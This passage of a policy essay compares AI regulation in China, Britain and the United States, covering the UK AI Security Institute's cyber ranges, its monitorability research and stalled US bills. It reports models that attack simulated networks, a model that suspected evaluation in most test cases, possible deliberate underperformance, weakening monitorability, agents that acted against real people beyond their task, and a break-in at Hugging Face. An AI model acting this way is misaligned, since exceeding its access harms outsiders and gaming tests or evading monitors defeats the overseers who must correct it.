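Courts have filled some of the gaps in regulation. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that makes providers of software-based AI services liable only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers must take more care with more autonomous systems. Bennett Moses thinks courts can settle this kind of uncertainty in existing law without a new statute.

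### Whether speed depends on the political system

Chinese legal scholars tend to present the narrow rules as a way to learn. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that AI's uses differ too much for one law to cover well, and that a general law written too early would consist of empty principles. He thinks ministries should deal with urgent problems first, so that lawmakers can later draw on what worked. Dai Xin of Peking University adds that regulators could reuse tools developed for social media, games and online shopping. This approach resembles Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct. But even Zhi wants registration and safety assessment eventually moved into a higher-ranking law, to give them more authority.

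Critics say China can move this fast because its officials face little restraint. Chinese courts cannot strike down a departmental rule, so a company that thinks a ministry has exceeded its powers can do little but lobby or obey. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials were testing models with large batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi. An employee of one company said it had failed the first time for unclear reasons, consulted its competitors and passed months later. The measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". An American agency that tried to impose official values on chatbots would almost certainly lose in court on free-speech grounds.

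The same discretion lets officials be lenient. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rules gave the Chinese public little protection and mainly signalled support for the industry. She warned that lax enforcement could end in accidents. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how an AI treaty might fail, describes how enforcement could become lax for frontier models. A regulator that depends on the ruling party is pressured by companies and local officials into accepting small omissions, such as a training run reported as smaller than it was. The example is imaginary, but the softening of the 2023 draft shows that Chinese regulators do respond to industry. Outsiders also have no independent court or press from which to learn what happens after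 a rule is published.

Regulators in democracies can also act quickly, so one-party rule is a poor explanation for China's speed. On 30 March 2023, before China had published even a draft, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there until the company made changes. The SEC had its circuit breakers in five weeks. Both regulators, like the CAC, used powers that a legislature had already given them. China differs in how widely its ministries can use such powers and how little anyone can do to stop them. A democracy could require AI services to be registered before release, as it already does for medicines, but its legislature would first have to pass a statute letting a regulator refuse registration, and a company could then challenge each refusal in court.

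## The UK AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report: expertise without power to compel

Britain has no law that would let a regulator refuse or delay a frontier model. Successive governments decided to build technical knowledge first, so that ministers could judge the risks themselves before writing rules. Pearl thought ignorance was the main obstacle to controlling advanced AI, and Britain shows how far a state can get by reducing that ignorance while putting off decisions about regulatory powers.

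### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on large general-purpose models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned about a race to build superhuman AI, became its chair in June and recruited researchers from companies and universities. On 2 November, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak launched the taskforce's permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute. The next government, led by Labour, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and leave bias and free speech to others.

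In 2025 AISI had about £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff, well over twice the size of the European AI Office's safety team a year later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting specialists who could have earned more in industry. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

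Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not let AISI test a model before release, although they had agreed to such tests at Bletchley. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since signed cooperation agreements. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had studied more than thirty frontier systems in two years.

Testers who get early access to a model may still have too little time to study it. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they had far less time with models before release than they used to, and that the computing cost of each evaluation had risen sharply (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety report on 17 November, around the time of the launch. AISI published its results on 1 December,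 about two weeks after the public could first use the model.

### What AISI may do, and the missing bill

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and no Act of Parliament gives it powers of its own. It can test a model that a company hands over or that anyone can download. It can also publish what it finds and advise ministers. It cannot make a company hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a fault, and it cannot fine anyone.

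Labour promised to change this in its 2024 election manifesto, which proposed binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. That autumn Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government then delayed the bill, partly because it did not want to diverge from the new Trump administration, and in 2025 it began to talk of a broader AI bill at some later date.

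The bill still had not become law in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* notes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and lists ten gaps, including no power to obtain a model or halt deployment, no duty to report incidents, and no controls on how companies use models internally. The MPs praise AISI's work but point out that it "is not a regulator". They add that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ."

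The government had already reacted to the summer's incidents. On 12 October, 88 days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it announced a set of measures, described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. The changes to the law were plans, so they do not yet count as a response. Britain started a taskforce five months after ChatGPT's release and opened an institute after eleven, but after four years it still has no binding rule for frontier developers.

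### The cyber tests

AISI tests models' hacking ability on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. It gives a model a broad goal, such as taking control of the network, and leaves it to plan the attack, carry out the steps in order and recover when one fails. A long attack is a better test than a set of separate puzzles because a model that is good at each step may still fail to link the steps together.

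One of the earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, poorly defended company. Its designers left a vulnerable route for the model to find, and an attack along it takes 32 steps. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in April 2026. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the same model did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

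AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. The designers did not plant a weak route this time, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness they had missed. The figures below for Zero Energy come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and those for The Last Ones come from Yellow.

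| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

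A fault in the testing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took five hours and eighteen minutes and cost about $50. AISI was most struck that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had never seen a model do in its ranges.

Several conditions limit what these results show. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the others. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching for intruders, so nobody knows whether the models would have escaped notice in a real company. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which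 left fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no passwords, they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The next version of the range will test that starting position separately from an attack that begins outside the network.

The setup error matters most, because getting in is often the hard part of an attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which suggests the extra access did not make the range easy. AISI notes, however, that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

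### When a test wears out

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer." Models beat it the first time AISI used it, about seven months after a model first completed The Last Ones. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 2.6-fold in the five months it takes to build such a range. The designers therefore have to plan for models that are well beyond the ones they can study and whose methods they have not yet seen.

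When models beat a range every time, the results give only a lower limit on their ability, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling". Twelve wins in twelve runs leave even that limit imprecise, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do as well about one time in twenty. Two models with perfect scores may also differ greatly in what they could do to a harder target. The time and cost figures remain useful even when models win every run. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time and about 40 per cent of the money, and falling costs affect estimates of how many criminals could afford such an attack.

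A law could require developers to test against the hardest range available, as chosen by a technical body, rather than name a particular test. Britain has a technical body that could do this, but it has not made such testing a legal requirement.

The results still had practical uses. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences at once, and AISI's findings supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the top category on its scale for cyber risk. But OpenAI wrote that scale, and OpenAI, not AISI, decides what must follow from a Critical rating.

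AISI has also found that dangerous tests can do harm. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October. The models that attacked Zero Energy in November had no internet access, which protects outsiders but makes the test less like a real attack. During the pause the companies could still release new models, because British law does not require them to wait for AISI's tests.

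### Models that suspect a test

A cyber range measures what a model can do when asked. AISI also wants to know whether a model will misbehave without being asked to, and whether a supervisor would notice. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and is meant to stop the agent before it does damage. AISI calls an agent "monitorable" to the extent that such checks can catch it misbehaving.

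In May 2026, AISI forecast, based on 25 interviews with experts, that this kind of supervision was likely to weaken unless someone intervened (summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). Its researchers then tracked the forecast in their tests of unreleased models. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make supervision possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." AISI's accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes models that solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. AISI thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

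Models have also become better at detecting tests. In AISI's alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that behaves well in such tests may behave well in general or only when it detects a test, and running more tests that it can detect will not settle which.

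Suppose testers run a hundred cases and the model behaves perfectly in all of them, but raises the possibility of a test in 96. That leaves only four cases in which it gave no sign of suspicion. A model that misbehaved half the time when it did not suspect a test would still behave perfectly in four such cases about one time in sixteen. The hundred runs would therefore give the testers rather weak evidence about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, which is the situation they care about.

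The 96 per cent figure does not prove that the model was pretending. The model may consider the possibility of a test and still behave as it otherwise would. It may also suspect a test during real use, in which case its good behaviour might continue there. But a model can suspect a test without writing anything about it, so the four remaining cases may also have involved suspicion.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. They can also find and suppress the internal activity associated with a model's suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, which suggests that the suspicion had been improving the model's behaviour. But outsiders can suppress this activity only if the developer gives them deep access to the model, which AISI can request but not require.

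A model's suspicion that it is being tested is much less of a problem for the cyber results. A model cannot fake breaking into a network, so twelve successful attacks show real ability even if it suspected a test. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a model could fail on purpose to look harmless. AISI can therefore be more confident when it finds that a model is dangerous than when a model appears safe, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a release needs confidence that the model is safe.

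This is close to Pearl's doubt that anyone can predict whether people will keep control of general AI. AISI has hired good people, seen models before the public did and correctly forecast a problem, but its advice to the prime minister was hardly more reassuring than his. In a letter dated 29 November, it warned Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI's results do not prove Pearl right, because he was speaking about machines far beyond those it has tested, but they do show that testers can learn a great deal about a model's abilities without learning how to guarantee its behaviour. A committee can act on such results in the meantime, because a model that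 can break into a hardened network needs tighter access and better containment whether or not anyone understands why it behaves as it does.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared scientific account of the risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. More than a hundred experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), including a writing team of more than thirty. AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who could comment on drafts but not dictate the text. AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also reviewed it. The published list of nominating countries includes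 China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The International AI Safety Report reviews research and makes no policy recommendations. It is intended to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

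This is Collingridge's dilemma applied to AI, except that waiting is less attractive. Collingridge assumed that people would learn a technology's effects as its use spread. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year, because more models could tell a test from real use or exploit loopholes in how testers scored them. AISI's later results suggest the same. Governments that wait will see more incidents but may understand less about the models that cause them.

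The International AI Safety Report 2026 acknowledges that AI develops faster than governments usually make policy, and that this speed makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern it. The report itself is also hard to keep current. Bengio explained that the field was changing too quickly, sometimes within weeks, for an annual report to keep up, so he and his colleagues published two short updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

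Even with updates, such a review describes a field that keeps changing. The February 2026 edition reported that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Those figures use a stricter standard than METR's time horizons, so the two are not directly comparable. Within two months of publication, a model had completed The Last Ones, and within five months OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. A minister who relied on the February edition in the autumn would have had a sound account of the types of risk, but an outdated idea of how close some of them were.

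The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its forty members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The panel covers more subjects than Bengio's report, which in 2026 narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier, but it too must summarise evidence without prescribing policy. The EU's scientific panel has slightly more influence because its alerts can start an evaluation, whereas no regulator has to respond to the UN panel.

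### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

One argument for building shared evidence first is that a legislature that writes detailed rules for a technology it does not understand may require useless tests, or set a threshold that soon catches the wrong models. Shared evidence also gives governments that distrust one another some common ground. Chinese and European officials who disagree about free speech can still agree that a model broke into a network, provided they accept the test. And a government without its own experts has to rely on companies' descriptions of their products. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as Britain's means of staying in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but also as being in a delicate position as demands for regulation grow.

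Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and his colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on evidence and also help to produce it, for example by making companies disclose more about their safety practices. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell put more weight on the danger of delay. They pointed out that industries such as tobacco had used demands for more proof to postpone regulation, and argued that governments should start with rules that bring evidence to light. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so people who accept the same account of the science can still differ about how soon to regulate.

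Casper and his co-authors have the better argument about access and incident reports, because companies hold most of the evidence that a government would be waiting for, as the RubyGems case showed. If a government has to know how common incidents are before it may require companies to report them, it will wait indefinitely. A duty to hand over a model for testing is also easy to revise or repeal. The argument for waiting for evidence is stronger against rules that prescribe a particular safety technique, since AISI has told the prime minister that it cannot vouch for any.

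AISI's record does not entirely support critics of advisory bodies, who think that good advice changes little when companies may ignore it. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that AISI and its American counterpart had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. The company restructured that part of its defences instead of only fixing the specific flaw. AISI's influence on GPT-6.2 Astra is less clear. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards for riskier cybersecurity requests and more vetting of customers who wanted fewer restrictions. As Thesis9 relays it, the statement does not credit AISI's tests for the change, and OpenAI's own Critical rating would have been reason enough to make it.

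Both companies had asked for the testing, and both could fix the problem without giving up a release. Advice works well in such cases because no developer wants its safeguards to fail in public. A company would have much more reason to ignore the advice if AISI found a danger that nobody knew how to fix and a rival was about to launch. No such dispute has become public. If one arose, AISI could publish its objections or take them to ministers, but ministers have no power to stop a release either. AISI has no partner like NIH, whose grants gave researchers a strong reason to follow the recombinant DNA committee's advice.

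Giving AISI legal powers could make companies less frank with it. They now show it unfinished models and discuss the models' weaknesses, but they might hold back if it could fine them for what it saw. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI's access to unreleased models has been under threat even without such powers, which weakens the argument for leaving it without them. Parliament could keep AISI as a research body and give the powers to a separate regulator, much as accident investigators work apart from the officials who license aircraft. The two bodies would still have to share some information, so companies would still be somewhat cautious.

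Britain's larger difficulty is that it hosts few of the leading developers. The Commons committee observes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, and the committee has asked for evidence on an international convention that same year. Until then, Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, as the EU does with the duties it imposes. But the EU can rely on companies wanting access to 27 countries, while an American developer might decide that Britain alone was not worth a delay and launch everywhere else first. AISI would then test the model only after people in other countries had begun using it.

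## The United States federal government: stalled bills, voluntary testing and the case for waiting

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the federal government could impose duties on them that Parliament could not easily enforce. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Presidents have instead acted through orders and negotiations, sometimes within weeks, but they or their successors could undo these measures just as quickly.

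### Orders that came and went

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale and could revoke licences. He also proposed outside audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a licensing plan that September. Three years later they were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead.

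President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The department was using this power by the end of January 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT's release. The European Union's first duties came 32 months after the release.

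The American reporting duty lasted about a year. President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished a regulation that would have made the reports routine. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government then opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it was worried about overregulation.

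### The testing centre

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the same time as Britain's. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic the following summer. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

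In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, calls the centre's testing regime voluntary and secret. She puts its budget at about $10 million a year, against the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on overseeing drugs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the FDA has thousands of products to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, which gives the centre about $2 million a year for each. But Britain spends several times the centre's budget on AISI, which still struggles to build tests faster than models beat them.

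Some members of Congress want to expand the centre and establish it in law, so that a president could not simply abolish it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved such a bill in June. A broader draft that month would have authorised $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would normally have to vote separately to provide the money.

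### Voluntary testing and an export order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release because it could find and exploit security flaws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

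The same month, the Commerce Department required export licences anyway for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. It did so in a letter to the company, a method that lets officials restrict a particular product immediately, without first writing a general rule. Anthropic had to suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

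The letter to Anthropic was both fast and binding, a combination Britain cannot match. It is less clear whether the department knew what to do. It had identified a real weakness, but the matter was settled in private talks, so other companies got no standard to follow. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

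In September the administration again turned to promises, this time in a White House accord with AI companies. Kornbluh quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding" and places it in a line of industry pledges that began with the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The accord is soft law, so a company that breaks it faces no fine, though it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That month a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." The coalition also complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

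In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). No federal statute requires such audits, but Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as amounting to approval before release. Kornbluh describes the testing as voluntary. Both descriptions can be true, because companies may feel pressure to volunteer after what happened to Anthropic in June.

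### The dispute over state laws

While federal duties were imposed and then withdrawn, several states passed their own AI laws, including California's on frontier AI. The administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop them. In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it as a condition of federal broadband money, hoping to satisfy the rules for budget bills, but the full Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 to 1. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

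Companies reasonably complain about having to satisfy fifty legislatures. A federal law could override, or "preempt", state laws on the same subject. But preemption is an attractive bargain only if the federal law is at least as strong as the laws it replaces, and for most of this period there was no federal law to offer. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the White House even told Congress, in a framework from earlier in 2026, not to create a new federal rulemaking body. The dispute over preemption has since delayed legislation more than any technical question has.

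### The bill that was ready

In April 2026, on the day Anthropic warned about Mythos, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted a bill to require safety testing. On 4 June they published a 269-page version called the Great American AI Act. Its main bargain was federal oversight of frontier developers in exchange for a three-year block on state laws about developing AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democrats' own AI commission opposed the bill within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

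On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face break-in, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. Developers would have to register and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In an emergency, the government could suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous model. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation,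 also describes this power. The bill would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

Progress then stalled. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests to the FRONTIER Act and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The *New York Times* reported that the Trahan–Obernolte bill and dozens of others were "on ice", according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had filed a bill after the break-in to let the government shut down risky models, but could not get enough interest. The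 chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee expected no vote on AI legislation until 2027.

Lack of drafting time cannot explain this, since the testing bill existed three months before the incident. Congress also had a bill in hand when the thalidomide scandal broke in 1962, but this time the sponsors and their colleagues could not agree on preempting state laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that many Democrats regarded preemption as unacceptable, and that their leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. Some also feared that Republicans would pass their own bill after the November elections. The Hugging Face incident embarrassed two companies but, unlike thalidomide, left no injured children for voters to see, which probably made it easier to keep arguing.

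### The proposals of December 2026

By early December, 20 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, three more ambitious bills had been proposed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. The details below come from Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Powers over developers |
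|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |

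Trahan's revised bill dropped preemption, which removed the main Democratic objection, but the bill also lost its Republican co-author as a result. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though he and Trahan are still talking. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, comes closest to what Altman requested in 2023.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most about events like the Hugging Face incident. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would add civil penalties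 and a duty to report incidents. The evaluators would also need containment rules, because a test can itself be unsafe. AISI's agents acted against real people during a government evaluation.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's latest doubling time held, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time. Even if Congress passed the bill on the first day of its new session in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, two years after the incident. Hashim and colleagues give no start date for the other two bills. The original FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for each set of rules, and a licensing system like Schiff's also needs rules and staff before anyone can apply.

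All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need some Republican votes to pass a law, and the president could veto it.

### The case for waiting

Many people think Congress has been right to hold back. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has defended "permissionless innovation" since his 2014 book of that name. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. Under the alternative, which he calls precautionary, developers must prove in advance that a product is safe. Thierer objects that laws written to prevent the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones, and that nobody can count the inventions a permit system has stopped. He would deal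 with problems as they appear, through courts, consumer protection law, insurance and social pressure. His main example is the internet, which American governments in the 1990s left largely free of advance approval and which American companies came to dominate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages: a method is invented, it is used in products, and people and organisations change their habits to take advantage of it. The last stage is slow. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, banks and courts have similar reasons to move slowly with AI, and many still use old statistical methods for important predictions. So a model's ability may double in months while its effect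 on the world grows over decades, which leaves time to learn.

They also distrust drastic measures aimed at superhuman AI. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies would concentrate power, create single points of failure and be hard to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls. They prefer what they call resilience, meaning measures that help society absorb shocks whatever their source, such as stronger computer security and incident reporting. They argue for postponing some kinds of regulation and starting others now.

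Parekh reports that President Trump has said regulation would hurt innovation and cede ground to China, and that he has called the safety risks a "hoax." His supporters can accept that the technology is dangerous and still argue that slowing only American companies would leave the danger in place and give a rival government more control over it.

### How the arguments fare after 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its models, so it did not depend on hospitals or banks changing their habits, and slow adoption did not prevent it. Parekh writes that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion may still be right about AI's effect on productivity or employment. It is less reassuring about agents with internet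 access, which can reach other people's computers as soon as a developer turns them on.

Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience offers a reply. A break-in is a familiar kind of problem, and standard precautions, such as giving software only the access it needs, would have reduced the risk. AI can also help defenders find flaws. Parekh notes that OpenAI had by then paused training for a second time since July, which suggests that a company can respond to danger without a law. But outsiders had little way to judge whether the pause was long enough or whether OpenAI had fixed the cause, and no federal law required it to report the incident. The reply is a good argument against rushing into licensing, but not against compulsory incident reports, which Narayanan and Kapoor's own approach would need.

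Thierer's approach depends on remedies applied after harm occurs, but these are uncertain for AI agents because it is unclear whether the federal hacking statute covers one that escapes. Supporters of permissionless innovation can answer that Congress should clarify liability without regulating releases. Trahan published a liability bill in October, which might attract people who would never vote for licensing. Thierer himself commented that month on state laws, saying there would be no effective national framework unless Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, got serious about preempting state frontier AI laws.

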